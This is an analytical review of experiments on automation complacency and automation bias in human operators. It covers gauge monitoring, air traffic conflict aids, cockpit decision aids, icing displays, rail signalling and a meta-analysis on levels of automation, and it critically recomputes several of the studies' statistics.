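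The results from the end of the last session are perhaps the most worrying. The automation was off, so people had to respond to all 16 faults in each block, and the red light never came on. Those who had worked with constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others in 20 minutes, so what they had learned about the gauges still affected their monitoring after the automation was switched off.

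In the second experiment in the 1993 paper, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability was constant or variable. This largely reconciles the paper with Thackray and Touchstone's null result, because their students also had only monitoring to do. The instructions may also explain part of the contrast. Thackray and Touchstone stressed the backup role. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Some of the poor monitoring may have come from following these instructions. But the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups heard the same instructions, so this cannot explain why only one group monitored badly.

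The ten-second limit may also make the 33 percent detection rate look worse than it is. If participants glance at the gauges at regular intervals and recognize every fault on sight, someone who looks every 30 seconds would catch a third of the ten-second faults, and someone who looks every 12 seconds would catch 83 percent. A difference of that size in how often people glanced could explain the difference between the groups. Looking every 30 seconds would be often enough for a tank that takes several minutes to overheat.

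### Ruling out other explanations

Later experiments used the same simulation and changed one feature at a time. Parasuraman and Manzey bring them together in their review.

The effect also appears when automation fails less often than once every five minutes, a failure rate no aircraft manufacturer would accept in a monitoring system it sold. In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in a session, and people who also had the tracking and fuel tasks were again less likely to catch the failure than people who only watched the gauges. Rare failures alone may not produce the effect, though. Thackray and Touchstone's aid failed only twice in two hours, and the students who used it caught almost as many of those conflicts as the students without it.

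People do not seem to have missed the failures just because the gauges were off to one side while the joystick task held their eyes in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen in 1997, and people still monitored constant automation poorly. In the same year, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone doing the manual task was already looking in the right place, but this did not remove the effect either. Putting the automated instruments in the pilot's line of sight is cheap and sensible, but on this evidence it won't solve the problem.

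People may also have been responding sensibly to a machine that was usually right, in which case they should watch a less reliable machine more closely. In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman lowered the reliability step by step and found that people caught more failures as the automation got worse. But even with very unreliable automation, they caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. The effect of reliability seems to conflict with the 1992 report, where 88 and 56 percent reliability gave about the same result. The subgroups in that experiment were small, though, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

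These experiments leave competition for attention as the best explanation, with less need to assume a complacent state of mind. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation that is consistent with this view. The simulation is made of simple connected units that learn from experience, and it reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the recovery when the operator gets the task back from time to time. The model was built to account for existing findings, so it is weak evidence about human minds, but it shows that researchers can explain the pattern without assuming that the operator is self-satisfied or has a low index of suspicion.

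### Air traffic control again, in 2025

Most of these experiments date from the 1990s and had participants watch gauges. An experiment at the University of Western Australia, published in 2025, returned to air traffic conflicts, with 192 participants who each experienced a single automation failure. It also varied the degree of automation. The lower-degree aid highlighted aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other and left the participant to resolve the conflict, while the higher-degree aid resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and others had both.

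| Aids the participants had | What failed | Missed failures, compared with the top row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolving only | Resolving | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points more |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points more |

Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine performance but make things worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The result in the bottom row is the opposite. People with the lower degree of automation, who still resolved every conflict themselves, were much more likely to miss the failure than people whose automation resolved conflicts for them.

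The likely reason is that the highlighting directed people's attention. When it missed a conflict, nothing on the screen drew attention to the two aircraft, and participants seem to have assumed that no highlight meant no conflict. The resolving aid alone did not show them where to look, so they presumably had to keep scanning. Ranking aids by how much of the task they do is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous their failures are, unless the ranking also accounts for how they direct attention.

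When the highlighting kept working, people noticed that the resolving aid had failed 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the resolving aid alone, a difference that can matter a great deal in air traffic control. The gain in accuracy is less certain. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so 8 percentage points is about four people. The 42-point difference is about 20 people and much harder to attribute to chance. Evaluators should test failures of the highlighting as well as failures of the resolving aid, because a test in which the highlighting always works will show it only at its best.

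Highlighting and resolving also differ from the gauge experiments because the participant has to work out a solution as well as notice a fault. Fewer studies using simple laboratory tasks have examined return-to-manual performance, meaning how well an operator does after taking a task back. In one test from the 1992 report, twenty-four young adults did the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks by hand for ten minutes. For three of the four groups, the computer then took over one of the tasks for ten minutes, and the participants took it back for another ten. They repeated this cycle four times. Performance after taking a task back was not significantly worse than before, and no worse than in the group that never had the automation.

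This result is reassuring only about short periods of automation, because ten minutes is too short to lose skill with a joystick and participants knew when the handover was coming. To study supervision, the experimenters built small irregularities into the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target, and asked participants afterwards what they had noticed. Participants reported half of the irregularities in tracking, 40 percent of those in the gauges and 25 percent of those in fuel management, the most complicated of the three tasks. The experimenters had discouraged them from actively searching, so these figures describe what people notice in passing. Supervisors may notice least when the automation is hardest to follow.

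### First failures, trust and personality

Some widely repeated claims about complacency have weaker support than the basic effect.

The first-failure effect is the idea that operators who have only seen automation succeed do especially badly at its first failure and much better at later ones. At first glance, Thackray and Touchstone's results fit this pattern. At the aid's first failure, aided students took 28.2 seconds to notice the conflict and unaided students took 14.1 seconds, a statistically significant difference. At the second failure, nearly two hours into the session, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

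However, the aided students barely got faster. The gap closed because the unaided students slowed down as they tired. A few very slow people also raised the first-failure average considerably, since times varied far more in the aided group than in the unaided group. If one failure were enough to make people watch more carefully, the participants with constant automation in the 1993 experiment should have recovered quickly, because they encountered failures every few minutes. Instead, they kept missing most of them for two hours. A first-failure effect may well exist where failures are truly rare and dramatic, but these experiments do not establish it.

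Other evidence suggests that people learn slowly from automation failures. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews a set of experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let a computer sort characters into letters and numbers while they corrected the position of a marker. The computer was right either 50 or 90 percent of the time. About 35 percent of the student participants used it in normal conditions and 50 percent when the workload was high, and the share using it did not fall after the computer failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

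The role of trust is also unclear. Bailey and Scerbo found in 2007 that people who reported more trust monitored less effectively, as would be expected if people check a machine less when they trust it more. But in an experiment with aviators at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, neither general trust in automation nor trust in the particular system predicted how much they used it. The kind of task and the workload did matter, and higher workload made the aviators more likely to go along with the automation. The workload effect fits Riley's finding that students turned to the computer more when they were busy.

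Even where trust and poor monitoring go together, the poor monitoring may be causing the trust. In the 1993 experiment, a person whose computer caught 9 of 16 faults in ten minutes, and who noticed a third of the 7 it missed, would have seen it succeed nine times and fail two or three times. The computer would have seemed about 80 percent reliable, when the true figure was 56 percent. The unnoticed faults cleared themselves after ten seconds and left no trace. A person who does not look therefore sees fewer failures and may trust the machine more. A questionnaire given at the end of a session cannot show whether trust caused the poor monitoring or resulted from it.

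Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built their Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to test the remaining claim, that some people are complacent by nature. According to Gawron, they gave its 20 statements to 139 undergraduates and used factor analysis to find groups of answers that vary together. There were five groups: general automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety-related complacency. Another 175 undergraduates gave similar results. One statement, that people save time by using cash machines rather than a bank teller, presumably separated automation enthusiasts from sceptics better in the early 1990s than it would now.

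The best evidence for the scale in Gawron's review comes from Prinzel, DeVries, Freeman and Mikulka, who tested 40 undergraduates in 2001 on the same three tasks, with the gauges automated. They split the students at the median score on the scale. In two 40-minute sessions, the students with high complacency potential monitored the automation less well than the others. Prinzel and colleagues concluded that personality helps determine who becomes complacent.

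Two details make that conclusion doubtful. The high scorers also did worse at tracking, which was entirely manual, so their trouble was not specific to automation. The complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at 0.60 with one about proneness to boredom. A correlation of 0.71 means that the two scores share about half their variance, so the scale may measure general absent-mindedness. An airline that used it to screen pilots could end up rejecting people for that instead of for complacency about automation.

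### How often a good supervisor would check

All of these experiments count a missed failure against the operator. Moray and Inagaki, who trace some so-called complacency to poor design, objected in 2000 that even an operator who divides attention perfectly among several duties will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears and then disappears. On their account, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, so experimenters have to work out that rate before calling anyone complacent. In a 2012 conference paper discussed by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones describes the operator making the same calculation, weighing the lower workload of checking less against the perceived risk of a failure.

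A simple inspection model makes the argument more precise. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from a real system. Suppose that an operator checks a machine every T minutes and that each check costs c, for example in attention taken away from other work. The machine fails λ times a minute on average, and every minute in which a failure goes unnoticed costs h. A failure can start at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for T/2 minutes before the operator finds it. The total cost is then

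cost per minute = c/T + λhT/2

Checking often makes the first term large, and checking rarely makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval between checks:

T = √(2c/(λh))

With c = 1 and h = 100, the results for a fairly reliable machine and a very reliable one are as follows.

| Average time between failures | Best interval between checks | Average delay in noticing a failure |
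| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 60,000 minutes | 35 minutes | 17 minutes |

Because of the square root, a machine that is 100 times as reliable should be checked a tenth as often, so its operator will take ten times as long to notice a failure. Suppose an experimenter plants a failure that lasts ten minutes. An operator who follows the best schedule for the less reliable machine will always catch it. An operator who follows the best schedule for the more reliable machine will catch it only 29 percent of the time, and will look complacent despite checking as often as they should.

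This is a good reason to be careful with the word "complacency", but it doesn't excuse every missed failure. The best interval between checks depends heavily on h. If an unnoticed failure does 10,000 times as much damage, the interval for the very reliable machine drops from 35 minutes to 21 seconds. The model also assumes that damage builds up steadily, as it might when a chemical process slowly drifts off target. A driver heading for a stationary car has only a few seconds to notice it in time. In that case no practical schedule of occasional glances is safe, so the driver has to watch the road or the designer has to deal with the hazard another way.

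The operator bears most of the effort and boredom of checking, while passengers or patients may suffer most of the harm from a failure. A checking schedule that is optimal for the operator can therefore be far too relaxed for everyone else. The problem is worse in the laboratory. In the 1993 simulation, the experimenters specified no penalty for missing a gauge fault, so nobody can calculate the optimal rate of checking without first deciding how much a miss mattered.

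In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) assigned costs to the way people divide their attention in a multi-task flight simulation and calculated the lowest-cost strategy. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher-cost monitoring behaviour, which agrees with the earlier findings of poor monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should make monitoring worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency was not a good explanation for the missed failures.

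In their model, the best strategy was the same whatever the reliability of the automation, whereas in the inspection model above, a more reliable machine should be checked less often. Both models can be correct for the costs they assume, because the "optimal" rate depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions. This weakens Moray and Inagaki's proposal as a practical test, though not as a criticism. A researcher can always make a group of operators look adequate or inadequate by adjusting the costs, unless someone has fixed them beforehand. For a real cockpit or control room, the people responsible for safety would have to fix those costs in advance.

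In the 1992 report, the people who caught far more failures did just as well at tracking and fuel management as the constant group. The constant group therefore did not perform better on those tasks by looking less. It may have saved some effort, but the report includes no workload ratings that would show whether it did, or how much.

The other reply to the optimal-sampling argument is that people can miss a failure while looking at it. If so, the number of glances is the wrong thing to optimize. Participants still missed failures when the gauges were laid over the tracking task, where they were already looking. Experienced air traffic controllers have also missed conflicts on a screen they were watching.

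Thackray and Touchstone's data support the same idea, although they did not record eye movements. They used the easy event, the three Xs, to gauge roughly how actively people were scanning the screen. Students with and without the aid noticed the Xs equally fast, at about the same speed throughout the two hours, and never missed one. Yet the unaided students became much slower at finding aircraft with matching altitudes, and the aided students took twice as long as the others to notice the aid's first failure. Both groups were apparently still scanning the screen but comparing altitudes less, a lapse that an eye tracker would have missed.

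## Experiments on following wrong advice in the cockpit and command room

In an early experiment on commission errors, where operators follow wrong advice, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992, *Electronic Checklists*) gave professional crews in a flight simulator contradictory evidence about which of two engines to shut down. Some crews had an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition and recommended shutting down the first engine, although the ordinary instruments indicated that this engine was recovering and the second was in worse shape. With the electronic checklist, 75 percent of crews shut down the first engine, compared with 25 percent with a paper checklist. The crews with the electronic checklist also discussed less information before deciding.

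Full crews are expensive to recruit, so percentages like these often rest on few cases. If each group had eight crews, for example, the result would be six mistakes in one group and two in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight.

In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots used to computerized cockpits. During simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, the engine alerting system falsely displayed a fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. All the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave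 the engine running.

Of these pilots, 67 percent also remembered seeing at least one confirming sign, although there had been none. A pilot who honestly reports having cross-checked a warning may therefore not have done so. The pilots broke a rule they endorsed, but the experiment had no group without the computer, so it can't show how many would have shut down the engine for a traditional fire bell.

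### An aid that prompts, compared with no aid

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment with 80 undergraduates that supplied the missing comparison group. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Each student kept a moving target aligned with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a symbol on a map passed a waypoint. Half of the students had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

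There were 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. The last row of the table below is calculated from the report's totals.

| Type of event | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid gave the right prompt | 88 | 94% | 82% |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 59% | 97% |
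| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 35% | about 100% |

The students with the aid made omission errors on 41 percent of the unannounced events and commission errors on about 65 percent of the wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for students without it, because the aid was usually right and the students without it missed many ordinary events. The aid did not make the task seem easier, reduce the effort students reported, or improve their tracking, so there is no sign that it freed attention for other work.

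The 97 percent in the middle row is slightly inflated because the experimenters counted any response to those six events, even the wrong button, as noticing the event. The 88 ordinary events required the right button. The same rule applied to both groups of participants, so the comparison between them is still valid.

### Why people follow the machine

Skitka gave Aviation Today three broad explanations for why people follow wrong automated advice. People like to save effort, and accepting a recommendation is easier than reading the gauges. They may also believe the computer is more capable than they are and defer to it as they would to an authority. And they may feel they share responsibility with the computer and so make less effort, as people clap less loudly in a group than alone.

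All three explanations predict that people will follow wrong advice, so an experiment has to look for conditions where their predictions differ. If people are saving effort, their errors should mostly disappear once checking takes no effort. If they overrate the computer, they should side with it even when they can see the contrary reading right beside its advice. If they are sharing responsibility, errors should depend on who else is on duty and who will have to answer for the result.

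Skitka ran three studies that removed the effort of checking the computer's advice. In the first, 70 students imagined that they were flying an aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students read how often each source was right and how far away the nearest airport was, and then chose which engine to shut down. Each student made this choice 18 times with different figures. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

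The average was 0.01, and people mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar studies with a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look at the other information, and that they don't discount it when they have it.

That conclusion fits the effort explanation, but the studies are a weaker test of the authority explanation than they seem. Skitka told participants how reliable both sources were, so nobody could overrate the computer, whereas a pilot in a real cockpit has to guess. In the aircraft study, the scores also formed two clusters that are not visible in the averages, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

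The joystick experiment provides better evidence against overrating. The aid announced 94 percent of the events, but students who used it estimated about 81 percent on average. They underrated the aid and still followed most of its wrong directives. Students who thought it gave wrong directives more often did tend to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes this correlation in reverse, as though trusting the aid more went with fewer errors, apparently because an estimate of failures was treated as an estimate of reliability. As with trust in the gauge experiments, the causation could run in either direction.

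Commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with students' belief that the aid had let them off-load responsibility. This supports the third explanation, but students answered after the session, and someone who had relied on the aid throughout would naturally agree with the statement.

Skitka's experiment with two-person crews tested shared responsibility more directly. Some of the 144 students worked alone, and others worked with a co-pilot who did multiplication problems and helped watch for events. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, so a partner should have helped a great deal. Each partner may have relied on the other,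 as the theory of shared responsibility predicts, or both may have been waiting for the same prompt.

The car and reactor studies also suggest a fourth explanation, that people prefer acting to doing nothing. In the reactor study, students tended to follow the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when the gauges indicated one (−0.38). In the experiments on commission errors, the aid generally recommended an action while the instruments indicated that people should do nothing or something else. Some of the errors may therefore come from a preference for action and have little to do with computers. An experimenter could test this by having the aid wrongly advise people to do nothing.

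Saving effort does not seem to fully explain why some pilots remembered signs of fire that were not there. Later process-control experiments found evidence that people make commission errors in three ways. Some skip part of the cross-check, some see the contrary reading but discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. Skitka's studies rule out discounting only for people who have plenty of time and know exactly how reliable each source is.

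### When a wrong aid is worse than none

Stalls caused by ice are particularly hard for pilots to diagnose because ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and pilots often can't see the tail. The usual response to a wing stall is to lower the nose and add power, but in a tail stall the pilot has to pull the nose up, so the right response to one is dangerous in the other.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. According to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), the team developing the icing system, each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had wing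 ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. The aid was right 70 percent of the time.

Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without the aid, 18 percent with correct information and 89 percent with wrong information. These figures allow a simple calculation of how often the aid may be wrong before pilots are better off without it. If p is the share of cases in which it is wrong, the stall rates with and without the aid are equal when

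88.89p + 18.08(1 − p) = 30.00

which gives

p = (30.00 − 18.08) / (88.89 − 18.08) = 11.92 / 70.81 ≈ 17%

An aid that is wrong more than about one time in six causes more stalls than it prevents. Correct information lowers the stall rate by 12 percentage points and wrong information raises it by 59, so one error cancels the benefit of about five correct indications. The aid in the experiment was wrong 30 percent of the time, which implies stalls in about 39 percent of cases, clearly more than without the aid.

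The 17 percent is a rough figure because the group without the aid had only nine pilots. Their true stall rate could easily be 25 or 35 percent, which would move the break-even point to 10 or 24 percent. The calculation also treats all stalls as equally harmful. If a stall after wrong advice were twice as dangerous, perhaps because the pilot keeps making the wrong correction, the break-even point would fall to about 7 percent.

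The students' results lead to a similar conclusion. The aid raised their success by about 13 points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 events where it failed. These gains and losses would cancel out if the aid failed on about 20 percent of events. It failed on 12 percent, so it improved the students' success overall.

Both calculations assume that people respond to wrong advice in the same way however often it occurs, which is probably untrue. People who use a more reliable aid have less reason to check it and may follow its rare errors more often. This matters little for the icing aid, because pilots already stalled in 89 percent of cases when its information was wrong. Even if they always stalled in those cases, the break-even point would only fall to about 15 percent. A less reliable aid might make pilots more careful and so do less harm than the calculation implies.

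### Advice on what to do, or a picture of the situation

When the information was wrong, pilots with either icing display performed worse than the unaided group. Sarter and Schroeder found that the decline was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions, and recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, however, thought that a command display might be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of some wrong actions. A pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and there may not be time for that when the aircraft is stalling.

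In 2007, Ericka Rovira and colleagues tested the effects of imperfect automation in a simulated military command task. Eighteen participants had to decide which friendly units should engage which enemy targets. One form of automation only organized the information, and three others recommended decisions to different degrees. Participants decided correctly 89 percent of the time without help and 70 percent when the automation was wrong. When the automation was fairly reliable overall, its errors did more harm if it recommended decisions than if it only organized information. When it was less reliable, errors from both kinds of automation reduced accuracy.

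After wrong advice, participants in the command task were still usually right, whereas the pilots in the icing study nearly always stalled. Correct automation also made decisions in the command task faster, a benefit that accuracy does not measure. An aid that was wrong more than 37 percent of the time could not improve accuracy, because even perfect accuracy on the other cases would not bring the average back to 89 percent.

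Later process-control experiments compared three aids that automated different amounts of the task, and did not reproduce the advantage of the less automated aid. People checked incompletely and followed wrong advice with all three. One plausible reason is that a wrong diagnosis misleads people whether or not the aid also recommends a remedy. Displaying the situation protects operators from a bad recommendation only if the display is right. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, too, people missed the most conflicts when the highlighting failed, although they were still making all the decisions themselves.

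A status display is therefore safer than a command display if the operator can see the raw data and has time to use it. If the operator has neither the data nor the time, it may simply work as a command display with an extra step, so "inform, don't advise" is too broad a design lesson.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

In the joystick experiment, wrong advice led to more errors than missing advice (65 against 41 percent). But students saw both kinds of failure repeatedly, and the scoring rules differed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, made a cleaner comparison by testing how people responded to an aid's first failure after a run of perfect advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process, and after the reliable run the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. A control group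 worked without an aid throughout.

People whose aid disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but confident wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues treat the effect of missing advice as complacency and the effect of wrong advice as automation bias.

An absent diagnosis is easy to notice, though, because the participant knows there is a fault and sees no advice. The students' aid failed silently, so an event without a prompt looked much like no event at all. A silent failure may be as dangerous as wrong advice, or more so, if nothing else draws the operator's attention. An evaluator should therefore test wrong recommendations, obvious loss of the aid, and silent misses separately.

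Designers of warning systems can often trade misses for false alarms by moving a threshold. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means doing nothing when it is silent. Many false alarms tend to weaken compliance, and many misses should weaken reliance. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested how an imperfect aid's bias towards misses or false alarms affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

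### How often the aid is wrong

The students' aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, and the icing aid was wrong on 30 percent of occasions. Experimenters plant this many errors to have enough to measure, but the resulting percentages are easy to misread. The 89 percent stall rate applies only when the aid is wrong, and is not an estimate of how often pilots with such an aid would stall overall.

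If the icing aid were wrong once in 1,000 cases and pilots behaved as they did in the experiment, the stall rate would be about 18.2 percent, compared with 30 percent without the aid. Wrong advice would still be almost as harmful whenever it came, but it would hardly affect the overall stall rate. An evaluator who reported only the 89 percent could persuade an airline to remove a device that prevents many stalls.

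This offers little comfort, for two reasons. Participants may learn to be careful from frequent errors in the laboratory, but an operator who has seen thousands of correct recommendations has not had that experience. Real errors are also likely to cluster in situations that the designers did not foresee. These situations will often be unfamiliar to the operator too, and Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm in unfamiliar conditions.

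The experiments also made wrong advice easier to detect than it would be in a real aircraft, because the students knew that their gauges were always right. A real gauge can fail, and if it shares a faulty sensor with the computer, both will be wrong in the same way. However, the students risked nothing by pressing the wrong button, while a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may lose the aircraft. The professional pilots in the simulator still followed the false fire message, so expertise does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice, but they too knew they were in no danger.

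Most of these aids gave a short instruction with no reasons. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that users of AI advisers have to adjust their trust when the system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources. A modern AI adviser can also explain its recommendation, which makes the conflict harder to spot. Reading a fluent explanation may feel like checking the advice, but the explanation comes from the same source and provides no independent evidence. The pilots could at least have looked for five other signs of fire.

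## Professionals in full-scale simulators

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who had just learned the task. A controller with ten years' experience might rely on an aid less than a student would, or might rely on it more, since Wiener thought that experience contributes to complacency. To find out, researchers need to study trained operators doing realistic work, and if the work is dangerous, they need a simulator. The most complete kind, a full-scope simulator, replicates a whole cockpit or control room and runs realistic scenarios in real time.

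Trained operators are hard to recruit, and small samples rarely support firm conclusions. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) describe this as a challenge for nuclear plant research in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, and it affects every study of professionals in this section to some degree.

### Controllers and signallers

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a planned system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. An automated aid warned the controllers of upcoming conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better manually than with the aid. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's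 review, those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less.

The laboratory effect therefore also occurs in professional controllers. Thackray and Touchstone's students, who only had to monitor, caught nearly every conflict their aid missed. The controllers had several tasks at once, which again suggests that competition for attention matters more than experience. The eye movements are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because the controllers chose where to look. A tired controller, for example, might both look at the radar less and notice less on it.

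In *Impact of Automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three ways of working in British rail signalling, all in everyday use. A signaller can set every train's route by hand, set up fixed routes that send every arriving train the same way, or leave the job to Automatic Route Setting, which reads the timetable and resolves conflicts between trains. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, worked each way for half an hour on a training simulator. Halfway through, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station. The signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale designed for their job.

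| | By hand | Fixed routes | Automatic Route Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload before the closure | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

Workload fell with each step up in automation, both before and after the closure. But the closure raised it by 1.9 points under Automatic Route Setting, compared with 1.1 points in the other two conditions. Balfe and colleagues connect this with "clumsy automation", which relieves people less when they are busy than when they have little to do.

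In the last row, signallers sat back for about 40 percent of the time with the most automation, compared with 2 percent when working by hand. This could look like complacency, but an observer coded it from posture, and a person can lean back and still watch carefully. The signallers sat up again after the closure. They also placed electronic reminders on signals, which are meant to protect a piece of track, to stop the automation from sending trains where they didn't want them. This suggests they had a fairly good idea of what the automation gets wrong.

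The experiment provides little evidence about automation failure because Automatic Route Setting kept running. The performance score covered the whole half hour, so it can't separate performance during the disruption from the rest. The session was also shorter than the several hours signallers normally work. Balfe and colleagues left out situation awareness because no validated measure of it existed for signalling.

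### Pooling eighteen experiments

Individual experiments comparing degrees of automation had given mixed results on the lumberjack effect. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 of them, from fields such as aviation and process control.

The analysts first ranked the conditions in each of the 18 experiments by degree of automation, with manual work lowest. The order was clear in every comparison.

They then ranked the same conditions by outcome. A difference counted only if the original experiment had found it statistically significant, and otherwise the conditions tied. The agreement between the two rankings is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Suppose that an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and that operators do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which don't differ. Two of the three pairs of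 conditions are in the predicted order and one is a tie, so

τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82

The analysts chose this method because few of the original papers reported effect sizes. But tau reflects only the order of the conditions, so a gain of half a second and a gain of half a minute can score the same. And an experiment too small to detect a difference scores zero, the same as one that convincingly shows no difference.

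These results come from averaging the taus across experiments. The significance tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Printed p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | .0005 |
| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | .29 | .042 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
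| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

The evidence in the first row is strong. The evidence on returning to manual control is weaker. Five of the nine experiments showed the predicted harm, so the result is in the direction the lumberjack claim predicts.

The 12 correlations between automation and workload give a t value of −1.28, as the meta-analysis reports, but the one-tailed p-value for 12 experiments is about .11, twice the printed .056. Two of the experiments found that workload rose steeply with automation. The meta-analysis therefore gives rather little support to the usual assumption that more automation means less work, although Balfe's later results with signallers fitted it well.

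The category "situation awareness" also combines answers to freeze probes with omission and commission errors, on the reasoning that a person who follows wrong advice didn't realize the automation had made a mistake. "Return-to-manual" covers only complete breakdowns. Errors caused by an aid that stays on and gives wrong advice, the failure that harmed performance most in the cockpit experiments, are therefore either counted as evidence about awareness or left out.

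### The boundary between analysis and action

Designers are most likely to use the finding about where the harm begins. Six experiments compared automation that gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. In these, the average correlation with routine performance rose to .68 and the one with return-to-manual performance fell to −.90. The analysts inferred a critical boundary between the second and third stages. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them. They advised that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over by hand is a serious concern.

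This is plausible, but the −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. The two correlations were −.82 and −1. Two of the meta-analysis's authors ran both experiments, using students as participants. A third result could change the figure a great deal.

It is unclear whether the boundary holds for failures other than a complete breakdown. In the icing experiment, wrong recommendations hurt pilots' performance more than wrong status information did, which fits the boundary. In the 2025 air traffic experiment, however, the people who missed the most failures had an aid that only highlighted aircraft and left every decision to them, which contradicts it.

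### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about professional work. In their roughly twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, they wrote, human factors models had been of little use for predicting performance. Only 4 of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments had participants who weren't students, and one of those used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Of the 12 correlations in these 4 experiments, 10 were zero, one was positive, from the icing pilots' routine performance, and one was negative, meaning that more automation went with worse routine performance.

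Excluding these four experiments raises the average correlation for routine performance from .51 to .66. Jamieson and Skraaning drily observed that removing the professionals would presumably improve the model's predictions for students.

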